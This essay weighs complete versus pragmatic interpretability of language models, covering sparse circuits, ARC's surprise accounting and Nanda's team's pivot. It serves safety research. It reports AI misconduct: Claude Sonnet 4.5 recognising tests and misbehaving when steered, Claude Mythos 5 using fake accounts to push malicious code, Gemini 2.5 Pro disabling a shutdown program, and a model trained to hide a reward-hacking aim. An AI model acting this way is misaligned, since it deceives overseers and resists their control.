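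| Model | Same text | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

OpenAI's sparse model looks about three times as interpretable as Pythia-70m on the easiest test and nearly forty times as interpretable on the hardest. Pythia's score falls by a factor of thirty between those tests, although the model and the rules stay the same. A weight that passes is still only partly explained, because the rule describes when the weight matters but not what it does in those cases.

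Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic about ordinary models. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, about 90% of neurons had one main job (counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately). In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

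These results are consistent with the low score for Pythia. A neuron can count as having one main function if its strongest responses share a theme, whereas a weight counts as explained only if a short rule accounts for most of its effect on the model's predictions. Cammarata also warns that the 90% figure depends on how many of a neuron's weak responses one counts, and advises against optimising any single score.

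### One prompt at a time

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used a method called circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model much larger than any of the sparse ones. They trained a set of features to imitate the model's layers of neurons, then replaced the neurons with these features. For a single prompt, they drew a graph of the active features and how strongly each influenced the others. For example, when they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas helped produce the answer "Austin".

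The strength of an arrow in the graph depends on how active the first feature is and how directly its output feeds into the second. The researchers hold the model's attention fixed when calculating this strength, so the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. Barez and colleagues add that the features only approximate the original neurons, and that the graphs are too big to understand without pruning.

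Anthropic's researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is more informative than most reports of success in the field, because researchers often choose examples that worked and leave out the failures, according to Barez and colleagues. But satisfaction is a judgement, and a satisfying graph could be wrong, so even a score of 100% wouldn't show that the researchers had explained the model. The figure also depends on which prompts they tried, so we can't treat it as a quarter of everything the model does.

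### Proofs and estimates

A mathematical proof doesn't depend on this kind of judgement. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed measuring how well a network is understood by how short a proof of its performance can be. They studied small networks trained to pick the largest number in a short list. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are nearly 17 million possible lists, and running a network on all of them would prove exactly how accurate it is. But that proof takes a very long time and uses no understanding of the network.

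A shorter proof has to rely on some fact about how the network works, such as that it attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. Such a proof usually guarantees less. It might show that the network is right at least 60% of the time when the true figure is 99%. The best result would be a short proof that guaranteed the full 99%. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing proofs on 151 networks, and found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network and that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

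The main difficulty was that an explanation leaves out many small irregularities in the weights. In practice these mostly cancel out, but a proof has to assume that they all do as much harm as possible at once, so a good explanation may still give a weak guarantee.

ARC avoids this problem by asking for estimates instead of proofs. Its strictest test, called surprise accounting, measures understanding in bits, where one bit is the surprise of learning how a fair coin landed. Researchers add the surprise of everything they had to check about the weights to any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy once they have the explanation. They fully understand the network if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it.

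For the network with 10 weights, ARC's researchers checked whether each weight was positive or negative and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1, which takes 14 bits. They compared two numbers in each of four regions, which takes another 4 bits. In each of the other two regions, the two numbers were equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, a coincidence that counts for 11 bits. The total is 40 bits, which ARC thinks is plausibly the number of bits that training put into the network.

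ARC's accuracy test is easier, because an estimate only has to be as accurate as one from running the network on examples. For the 432-weight network, 10,000 examples would typically give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would still consider it a major breakthrough to pass this test for most of the larger networks in AlgZoo.

Several people have attempted the challenge since January 2026. One found a simple formula that closely matches four neurons in the 432-weight network. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another person worked out which neurons are active at each step, which turns the rest of the calculation into ordinary linear algebra. Both results improve on ARC's partial explanation, but neither included an estimate of accuracy good enough to settle the challenge.

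AI agents have helped with the related problem of estimating the average outputs of networks with random weights, using limited computation. ARC launched a contest on this problem in 2026. ARC's formulas beat sampling on networks with wide layers but fail as the number of layers grows. The networks in the first round had 32 layers of 256 neurons. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry, one of the 311 entrants, reports that people said in nearly all the final accounts of their methods that AI agents ran most of the experiments.

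The most successful published methods still ran the network on cleverly chosen sample inputs. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formulas would have placed only about fifth. This is weak evidence about explaining trained networks, because a random network has learned nothing to explain. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

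Nobody is close to explaining the largest models. As *Returning to ARC* points out, anyone can give GPT-5.6 a set of random maths problems and measure what fraction it solves, but nobody can predict that fraction from how the model works, and there seems to be no hope of doing so soon.

### A score of zero

Gao writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the strictest measures anyone can think of give "a score of precisely zero" to every existing method. Gao takes this to mean that the field has plenty of room to improve. A sceptic could conclude that nobody has come any closer to complete understanding.

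Neither conclusion follows from the zero, because years of steady progress could produce the same score as no progress. Suppose researchers replace all 100 parts of a network with explanations, and the fractions preserved by each explanation multiply. If each explanation preserves 80% of what its part does, the network keeps almost none of its performance. If researchers halve every error, so that each explanation preserves 90%, the network keeps 0.9¹⁰⁰ of its performance, or about 0.003%, which still looks like zero. At 99% it would keep 37%, and at 99.9% it would keep 90%.

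In Edvardsson and Hansson's terms, an aim is not evaluable with a measure that always gives zero, but it may still be approachable. ARC's results suggest that this aim is approachable on a very small scale, because the 10-weight network passes the strict test of surprise accounting and the 32-weight network more or less passes it. Researchers could therefore track the size of the largest network they fully understand.

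Gao's solution is to use weaker measures for now and replace them with stricter ones as methods improve. The sparse circuits show that this can work, since they are much smaller than the circuit in GPT-2 and passed a harder ablation test. But this progress came largely from changing the networks. In Pythia, an ordinary network, only 0.4% of the weights were found to be interpretable. Closeness to complete understanding, like closeness to the truth, also depends on how it is measured, so a better score on a weak measure may be misleading. Anyone who had tested the rules for Pythia's weights only on the text used to write them would have believed that 12% of the weights were interpretable.

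So the aim seems approachable for tiny networks, and for simple behaviours in networks built to be understood. It is still hard to tell whether it is approachable for ordinary language models, because poor explanations can score well on the weaker measures and the strictest measures can't yet distinguish a better explanation from a worse one. Researchers could compare the two kinds of measure on networks like those in AlgZoo, which are small enough for both. If the explanations that recover more loss or survive more ablations there also leave fewer bits of surprise, researchers will have some reason to trust the weaker measures on larger networks. If they don't, a rising score on a large model may have little to do with how well researchers understand it.

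## The case for aiming at partial, useful understanding

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind found that improving a score can teach researchers little. The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, and their copies of a model's activations became more accurate, but nobody could say what a better copy was good for. A perfect copy would have been wonderful but seemed unrealistic, and it was unclear what a smaller but nonzero error meant. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after announcing the team's change of aim, Nanda said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024. The team learned more once it started asking what people could do with the method.

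### Why the team changed its aim

The team had hoped that autoencoders would break any activation into parts that people could understand. But the autoencoders' copies of activations still contained errors, and larger autoencoders found new concepts in the error left by smaller ones. This suggests that the error is more than noise from overlapping features, and that the copies still miss some of what the model represents.

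*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that models have also become harder to explain. A modern model may write pages of reasoning before it answers, choose its words partly at random and use tools such as a web browser. Explaining its behaviour therefore means explaining many runs of the network and how they affect one another.

Researchers kept getting useful results from explanations they knew were incomplete. The team interprets this to mean that a network has some clear structure, which accounts for the main factors in its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also help it perform well. Researchers have made progress on the clear structure and very little on the rest. If most of the practical value lies in the clear structure, early work brings most of the benefit, and it makes sense to stop well short of a complete explanation.

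Wiblin says Nanda moved from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Suppose complete understanding would be worth 100 and has a 5% chance of success, while a set of useful tools would be worth 10 and has a 60% chance. The expected values are 5 and 6, so aiming for the tools is better. But if complete understanding had a 7% chance, aiming for that would be better, and nobody can estimate such chances to within two percentage points. The calculation also omits any tools that people might build while pursuing complete understanding, and the team grants that ambitious work has produced some.

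### A claim about the next researcher

Nanda's team calls reverse-engineering networks one bet among several, and does not say that people should stop trying it. It claims that the "marginal interpretability researcher" is likely to do more good by working on tasks that matter for safety, using modern models. Similarly, a hospital with twenty surgeons and one anaesthetist should hire another anaesthetist next, even though surgery is still valuable.

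The claim therefore depends on how many people already do each kind of work, which the team admits is hard to tell. It thinks most people in the field follow their curiosity, but not all of them are trying to explain whole networks. The advice is also for people who share the team's main aim of making advanced AI turn out well and who want their work to be useful within about ten years. Someone who doesn't expect dangerous AI until 2060 has less reason to hurry, although the team thinks she would still learn faster if she tested her ideas regularly.

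More controversially, the team wants to judge even ambitious projects by their results on practical tasks. It holds work on very small models to an especially high standard, because the quirks of those models may not carry over to the best ones. That standard would be hard for ARC's work on tiny networks to meet.

### Testing a model that recognises tests

The team's main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published with the model, describes 100 invented situations in which an AI at work could benefit from doing something wrong. In one, a company is about to discover the AI's misconduct, and the AI has a chance to delete the evidence without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in all 100, but more than 80% of the time it also wrote that the situation looked like a test.

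Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will have a perfect record in tests, just as a driver who slows down only near speed cameras will never be caught by one.

To find out whether this was happening, Anthropic's researchers tried to make the model treat the situations as real. They ran it on two short texts, one about an AI undergoing a test and one about an AI talking to a user, and recorded the activations at the end of each. The difference between the two,

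v = h_test − h_real,

should roughly represent the idea of being tested. They then subtracted a multiple of it from the model's activations at every word:

h′ = h − αv.

The difference v is called a steering vector, and α sets its strength. The researchers found a suitable α by trial and error, because too small a value changes nothing and too large a value makes the model produce nonsense.

The researchers tried 14 vectors, four from pairs of texts and ten from the features of a sparse autoencoder. All 14 made the model mention testing less often. The highest rate of misbehaviour was 8–9% of the situations, and most of the other vectors gave rates between 1% and 5% or no misbehaviour at all. The model never misbehaved when they used ten randomly chosen features instead, so the misbehaviour was not just damage from a strong push in any direction.

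| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions testing | Misbehaves normally | Misbehaves when steered | Older Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances to gain by wrongdoing | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

Nanda's team gives the steered rate as roughly 8%. This is correct for the most effective vector on one set of tests, but it is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves outside tests. With eight cases in 100, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, and choosing the highest of 14 results tends to exaggerate the effect.

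The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the one in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which says that the tests "weren't measuring alignment; they were measuring evaluation awareness." Even when steered, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as Sonnet 4. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more than the final one under the same steering, so training had also improved the model's behaviour in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests. Anthropic adds that the model may not have been trying to fool anyone, since signs of a test might simply trigger its ethical training.

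Another possible explanation is that a vector represents ethical behaviour as well as testing, so subtracting it would directly make the model less ethical. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because the texts used to make the vectors don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out.

A model with a known habit allows a cleaner test. Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, a kind of label, to computer programs only during evaluations. Steering made it write programs much as it did outside evaluations, even when the prompt clearly showed that it was being evaluated. Type hints have nothing to do with ethics, so the vector can't have worked here by making the model less ethical. But a habit that researchers train into a model on purpose may be easier to suppress than one it picks up in ordinary training.

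Anthropic's researchers got their result without understanding how evaluation awareness works, and they say they still don't. Their partial understanding was enough to reveal a weakness in the tests but not to measure it. They have continued to examine the internals of new models, including Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of that model's system card.

Researchers still have no reliable way to stop models from recognising when they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the British government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models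 recognised the test. If steering could reliably suppress this awareness, they could settle the question.

### What sparse autoencoders turned out to be good for

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could discover an aim hidden in a model. They trained the model to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers. First they gave it invented documents describing the errors, for example that the system gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these errors and not to reveal its aim. Four teams who didn't know the aim tried to find it. The three with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed.

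This doesn't prove that looking inside the model made the difference, because the fourth team also lacked the training data. Nanda's team points out that a small fraction of that data was obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for text on a given subject. Developers who feared that a model had picked up a hidden aim by accident would probably have no such documents to find.

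Autoencoders are still useful when nobody knows what to look for. In another project, researchers studying why models invent facts came across features that were active only for people and things the model had learned about. They could steer with these features to make the model invent answers about unfamiliar names or claim ignorance about familiar ones.

When researchers already know which concept they want, simpler tools usually do better. To detect harmful requests, for example, they can collect harmful and harmless ones and train a linear probe, which gives each request the score

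s = w·h + b.

Here h is the model's activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b so that harmful requests get high scores. Nanda's team predicted that a probe using only a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of request, because the features stand for recognisable ideas. This was mostly wrong. One likely reason is that an ordinary probe can also use information in the activations that the autoencoder leaves out. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. Another group found them better at detecting personal information, such as names and addresses, but not when all the text was in English.

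Nanda's team decided that autoencoders were useful but did not justify the amount of work the field was putting into them. The team doubts it could have reached this conclusion by measuring how accurately autoencoders reproduced their inputs. It also cites the Sonnet case, where a vector made from a single pair of texts worked best. That comparison is slightly unfair to autoencoders, because in longer tests with a simulated user, one of the two vectors that stood out for causing several kinds of bad behaviour was an autoencoder feature.

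Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving a series of maths problems, sometimes disabled a program that was about to shut it down. The behaviour looked like self-preservation, because the model did this even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. They read the reasoning the model wrote before it acted and found that it was treating the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the problems. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still resisted occasionally, so the same explanation may not fit every model.

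### From a distant aim to a task for today

The audit by Marks and colleagues shows how researchers can derive a proxy task from a larger problem. Suppose they want to catch an AI that is secretly working against its developers. That problem is too broad to test, so they pick one part of it, such as identifying the hidden goals of powerful future systems. Because those systems don't exist yet, they plant a goal in a current model and ask colleagues to find it without telling them what it is.

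Nanda's team proposes checking a research task by asking whether, if you succeeded at it, you would believe you had made progress on the larger problem. Making an autoencoder's reconstructions more accurate fails this check, because nobody knows which problem that would help solve.

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang found a task that passes this test. They wanted to control what a model learns from data that nobody can clean up. For example, a capable model might detect hints in its training data that it is being trained. Their task was to train a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and to stop it from learning the cue without changing the data. After several failures, they succeeded by removing the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

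The team also leaves room for curiosity by advising researchers to explore freely for a fixed time, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would show whether they have learned anything. The task can be as simple as checking a prediction that might fail, for example that adding one sentence to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving its user. It should concern what the model does. Showing that steering makes a model more likely to commit blackmail is better evidence than finding a feature that merely seems to represent testing.

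Like Sweden's interim targets, a proxy task is useful only while success at it brings the larger aim closer. Suppose that in 90 of the 100 lies in a test set, the model first writes something like "I should lie now." A detector that recognises only this kind of admission will score 90% but miss every lie without one. Researchers who keep adjusting the detector to raise its score may make it better at spotting admissions but no better at spotting lies.

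The Sonnet work could have gone wrong in a similar way. If the researchers had aimed only to stop the model from mentioning tests, they would have been satisfied with vectors that did so without changing its behaviour. If they had searched for the vector that produced the most misbehaviour, they might have found one that causes misbehaviour directly, and learned nothing about tests. Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic team that did the work, finds tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. Nanda's team thinks this approach suits Lindsey's group, because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, but thinks most researchers need more discipline.

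### Does usefulness crowd out understanding?

Critics think it is risky to judge interpretability by such tasks. Studying a model's internals is slow and expensive, which puts these methods at a disadvantage compared with asking the model questions or reading its reasoning. If researchers keep only the methods that perform best, they will drop work that taught them something but didn't improve the result. They could end up getting results more slowly than people who care only about results, while also learning less than people who care only about understanding.

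A newer method, in which researchers train a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary English, illustrates the worry. The descriptions may help people monitor the model, but nobody can tell which part of the activations led to a particular description, and the descriptions may include thoughts that the activations don't contain. Someone who judged the method only by whether it caught more bad behaviour might never notice these problems.

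Nanda's team answers that a task can test understanding directly, as the audit was meant to do, and that the team welcomes complicated methods if they work where simple ones have failed. This is a good reply to the charge that practical tasks ignore understanding, but a less convincing one to the worry that they draw researchers towards easy successes, since searching through documents could solve even the audit. Comparing a method with simple tools is a fairer way to decide what to use today than what to develop, because new methods often do no better than old ones at first, as with Copernicus's system. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity without a task in mind, though its members disagree about how many.

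### Mistaking part of the explanation for the whole

Partial explanations of AI models can do harm by giving people false confidence. Barez and colleagues list this among the risks of interpretability, and warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

Nanda gave Wiblin the example of a model that researchers had edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed to have replaced the stored fact, because the model gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. But if someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered Rome. The edit had apparently left the old fact in place and added a much stronger signal for Rome that overrode it.

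The distinction between removing knowledge and suppressing it matters if a company wants to publish a model's weights after trying to remove what the model knows about biological weapons. If the company has only suppressed the knowledge, people who download the model can undo the suppression far more easily than they could teach it the knowledge again. Asking the model about such weapons would not reveal whether the knowledge was removed or suppressed.

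Deception is a harder problem because, as Wiblin put it to Nanda, people might understand 90% of what happens in a model while the deception is in the other 10%. Early gains in understanding are worth much less if dangerous behaviour comes from messy rules of thumb that nobody has explained. Nanda agrees that interpretability cannot provide certainty, and recommends combining several imperfect safeguards.

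This works less well if the safeguards tend to fail together. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 20% of dangerous plans. If they fail independently, 0.8% of the plans get past all three, but if they all miss the same plans, 20% do. Evaluation awareness could make safeguards fail together, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass any number of tests.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives some idea of how much assurance present methods provide in combination. It argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. Its evidence includes experience with earlier models, alignment tests and monitoring of how staff use the models. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes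 that Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of their training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. In its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also agreed that the risk was low, but warned that Anthropic's evaluations could miss misaligned reasoning.

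Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The review also covers much more than interpretability, so it is only indirect evidence about what partial explanations can do. It still counts against treating present methods as sufficient, especially since limited capabilities will provide less reassurance as models become more capable. But it does not show that Nanda's team chose the wrong aim, because nobody could have given METR a complete explanation of these models.

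## The case for still aiming at complete understanding

Leo Gao accepts that nobody can yet explain a large model completely, but thinks researchers should keep trying. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* gives roughly this argument:

1. A deep understanding of a network can answer questions that its behaviour leaves open, such as whether it is scheming, meaning that it behaves well only until it can safely pursue aims of its own.
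2. Such understanding will also apply to future AI systems, which will probably be very different from today's.
3. Researchers can measure their progress towards it.
4. Complete success would be extremely valuable.
5. So researchers should aim at complete understanding, even though it may be impossible.

Gao added in a comment that this was a personal opinion and not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team. OpenAI's announcement of the team's work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), is more guarded. It calls the research "a very ambitious bet" and acknowledges that attempts to reverse-engineer models completely have so far been less immediately useful than reading the reasoning that models write down.

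### What looking inside can settle

Gao compares ordinary testing to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time. Each run gives the programmer a small and possibly misleading clue. A debugger, which pauses the program and shows all its values, may immediately reveal that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong.

Comparing interpretability to using a debugger makes it sound easier than it is, because a debugger shows values that programmers have named, such as "price" or "age". Researchers can already read every number in a network, but they don't know what most of the numbers stand for.

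Still, evidence from inside a model can help distinguish an honest model from a scheming one, even if the two behave identically in every test. If we think there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and then find a pattern of activity that is five times as likely in a scheming model as in an honest one, the chance rises to about 36%. This is a good argument for looking inside, but recognising one such pattern falls far short of understanding the whole network.

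Researchers who look inside a network may also find more than one explanation, as Méloux and colleagues did, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that this is usual. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks that had learned to combine operations such as rotations and reflections. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how the networks did it. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader one. The example shows how easily people can believe too early that they understand a network. But it also supports Gao's view, since researchers who wanted only a useful explanation might have stopped at the first.

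### What carries over to later models

Developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. Gao compares them to someone who changes settings in a faulty program until it happens to run. Gao says many pragmatic methods will definitely fail eventually, and their users are just hoping they last long enough.

This is a good reason to find out why a method works, but people can know that without knowing everything about the method. An engineer who knows that cables hold up a bridge also knows not to cut them, even if she has never counted the bolts. The finest details of one model may be the least useful for understanding the next, because the next model will have different weights. Simon and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers have mostly described which mechanisms networks learn, and have done much less to explain how and why those mechanisms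 form. Such an explanation would probably apply to more future models than a complete map of one present model would.

Gao might reply that researchers need to understand at least one model completely to find out which patterns recur. Fully understanding GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, would teach them a lot about how to make an understandable GPT-2. Gao and colleagues hope to eventually train a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which they think could help people develop a general theory of cognition.

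Biology offers mixed evidence for this hope. In 1986 biologists published a map of a small worm's 302 neurons and their connections. The map has been useful, but it doesn't explain the human brain or even let biologists fully predict what the worm will do. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind is also sceptical. It expects the first truly dangerous AI systems to be fairly similar to today's, and finds it hard to predict which discoveries will carry over to very different systems.

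### A large prize and a small chance

Gao ends by saying that the point of research is to make "big bets with big payoffs". The size of the payoff wouldn't matter if complete understanding were impossible, but Gao says only that it may be, so the bet could still be a good one. Justifying the bet also requires some idea of the odds, since people could defend almost any project by imagining a large enough payoff.

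Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned to it as executive director in 2026, has estimated them. In *Returning to ARC* he gives the group about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks its work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If all of this came from complete success, success would have to remove about a fifth of the risk:

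0.1 × 0.2 × 20% = 0.4%.

So the bet doesn't require an enormous prize, but it does depend on the 10% figure, which is a personal judgement. At 1%, the reduction would be a tenth as large.

His estimate rests on two assumptions. Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. He gives less than an even chance to the much riskier assumption that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour. His evidence for the second is that mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and reliably explained them the same way. If training can find a network's behaviour, perhaps a similar process can find the explanation. But mathematicians study patterns simple enough for a person to notice, so their success may be weak evidence about patterns that only training can find.

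Another advantage of ARC's plan is that its researchers may learn fairly soon if it won't work. Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that they would know within 6 to 12 months. A hypothetical project might have a 10% chance of success, be worth 100 if it succeeds, and need ten years of work at a cost of 2 a year. If people have to commit to all ten years, its expected value is 10 − 20 = −10, and they shouldn't start. If they can recognise failure after one year, the average cost falls to 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, and the expected value rises to 10 − 3.8 = 6.2.

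This makes Gao's third premise more important than it looks. Researchers need to measure progress partly so that they know when to stop, and they can't tell that from a measure that gives zero to both hopeless and promising methods. Gao argues that AI companies made models much more capable without a precise definition of general intelligence, so interpretability researchers can also manage with imperfect measures. But a model that solves more problems is useful even if nobody agrees on what intelligence is, whereas an explanation may score better without being any more useful.

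Gao admits that researchers also have little incentive to adopt stricter measures, since a paper that applies a harder test to a familiar kind of circuit doesn't look more impressive than earlier papers. Gao proposes that the field value rigour more highly.

### Training against a signal

A commenter under Gao's post gives another reason to want more than partial understanding. Many safety methods produce a signal, such as a score for how deceptive a model seems, and developers want to use it to make better models. But if they train a model to lower its score, the model may learn either to be honest or to be deceptive in ways that the score misses, since the training rewards both. Developers can instead train several models without the signal and keep the one with the best score. This is safer, but it still favours deceptive models that the score misses. There may therefore be a limit to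 how much partial methods can help, because a good score becomes less reliable as developers optimise for it more.

Christiano similarly worries that training a model on its behaviour may teach it to avoid penalties rather than misbehaviour. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He expects many of them to fail together, and thinks developers could then gain months or years of extra time but probably not decades, so he wants to prepare a replacement now. He also says developers could push existing methods much harder than they do, and considers this one of the main arguments against a project like ARC's.

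The commenter suggests that deeper understanding could raise the ceiling in two ways. First, developers who knew why a model deceived people could correct the cause, for example by changing the training data, and would have less need to push on the signal. This seems right, but finding the cause of one fault may not require understanding the whole network. Second, the commenter thinks a deeper method may be harder for a model to evade. Barez and colleagues are less hopeful, and warn of an arms race "with no clear endpoint" in which better methods increase the pressure on models to become harder to inspect.

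Complete understanding has one advantage over a deception detector. When a detector finds nothing, developers can't tell whether the model is honest or the detector has failed. If they instead required a complete explanation of every model, a model that had become harder to understand would fail the requirement, and they could refuse to use it. This would work only if they could recognise an incomplete explanation and were willing to reject a capable model because they couldn't explain it. Nobody could apply this rule to large models today, because none would pass.

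### Ruling out hidden behaviour

Developers would most like to know that a model contains no dangerous behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe ambitious interpretability as the most suitable approach for getting such a guarantee. They imagine researchers who examine 30% of a model's computations and find no circuit for deception, though there could be one in the other 70%.

This suggests that understanding a model has a threshold payoff, with most of the benefit coming at the end. Whether that is true depends on where in the model a dangerous mechanism is likely to be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains one, and that researchers always recognise it when they explain the part that contains it. The table shows the chance that the model contains a dangerous mechanism after they have explained some of it and found nothing. In one column the mechanism, if it exists, is equally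 likely to be anywhere, and in the other there is a 90% chance that it is in the last tenth they explain.

| Share of the model explained | Mechanism equally likely anywhere | Mechanism probably in the last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 7.2% | 9.7% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Researchers gain something from every part they explain if the mechanism could be anywhere. But if it is probably in the part that is hardest to explain, they can understand nine-tenths of the model and be hardly any safer. The second case is a concern because rare behaviour may depend on the messy rules of thumb that researchers have made the least progress on, and because training against a detector may favour mechanisms that researchers can't easily find.

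This creates a problem for Gao's argument. The harder it is to rule out danger without a complete explanation, the more reason there is to want one, but the less anyone gains from a partial one. People who think complete understanding is impossible therefore can't count the guarantee among the benefits of pursuing it, though they can still count better tools, finding the causes of particular faults, and whatever carries over to later models. For people who think complete understanding may be possible, the value of the guarantee depends almost entirely on how likely success is.

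Researchers may be able to get some of the reassurance another way. ARC wants to estimate how often a model will do something rare from how the model works, without waiting for it to happen. In a reply to a question about *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the example of estimating the probability that people investigating a particular incident would find something that looked horribly wrong. The estimate should jump when the model starts trying to take over, even if the word "takeover" appears nowhere in the explanation. He concedes that this would fail if the takeover was so successful that no investigation would reveal it. The approach also still requires completeness, because ARC wants its explanations to capture all the structure that a model has learned.

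Even a complete explanation of a model wouldn't establish what the model should do, so a guarantee that it never does X is useful only if people have chosen the right X. Another commenter on *Returning to ARC* objects that the same action can be helpful in one situation and manipulative in another, depending on what the people involved want and know. The model's weights don't determine which it is. Barez and colleagues similarly say that understanding how a model refuses requests doesn't establish which requests it should refuse.

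### Does the weaker aim become the pragmatic one?

The sharpest reply to Gao comes from the commenter who argued that hidden structure anywhere in a network could make an answer about it wrong. If Gao drops the demand for certainty and asks only for answers much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods, the commenter says, it is unclear why anyone should call the aim ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter likes most of the projects Gao recommends and expects many to be useful for very different future systems, but objects to arguing for a "probably impossible" goal by saying how good it would be to reach it.

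Pragmatic and ambitious researchers can work differently even if both expect to end up with partial explanations. Once a pragmatic researcher has built a reliable detector for harmful requests, she can move on to another problem, while an ambitious one still wants to know what the detector responds to and why it sometimes fails. The ambitious researcher treats whatever she can't explain as unfinished work, as Rescher's police chief treats the files that are still open.

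This answer preserves the distinction, but it makes complete understanding a direction to work in. Gao's argument about the size of the prize was about reaching a target. The unexplained part also may not always be the best thing to work on next. After explaining most of a model's behaviour, a researcher might do more good by studying another model than by working on the rest for five years.

A mathematician who commented on Gao's post suggested that researchers might divide all the relevant inputs into small groups and explain the network completely on each, even if no single explanation covered them all. This aim would differ from the pragmatic one and might be attainable. But there could be far too many groups, and a model in use will receive inputs that nobody included in any group.

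### Building networks that people can understand

Researchers can also keep the aim and change the network. Gao and colleagues did this with sparse models, whose circuits are much smaller than those of ordinary models. Barez and colleagues think such work blurs the line between the two programmes, because it makes a practical change to a model's design to pursue the ambitious aim. They add that it may turn out to be a separate kind of engineering, in which developers also optimise models for ease of understanding.

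This avoids the objection that the weaker aim is just the pragmatic one, because the aim is still complete understanding, but of a network that people have chosen partly because they can understand it. The main obstacle then becomes the compute needed to train sparse models. Gao and colleagues also haven't yet found a way to scale these models past tens of millions of nonzero weights without making them harder to interpret. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, though a sparse model might match it with fewer.

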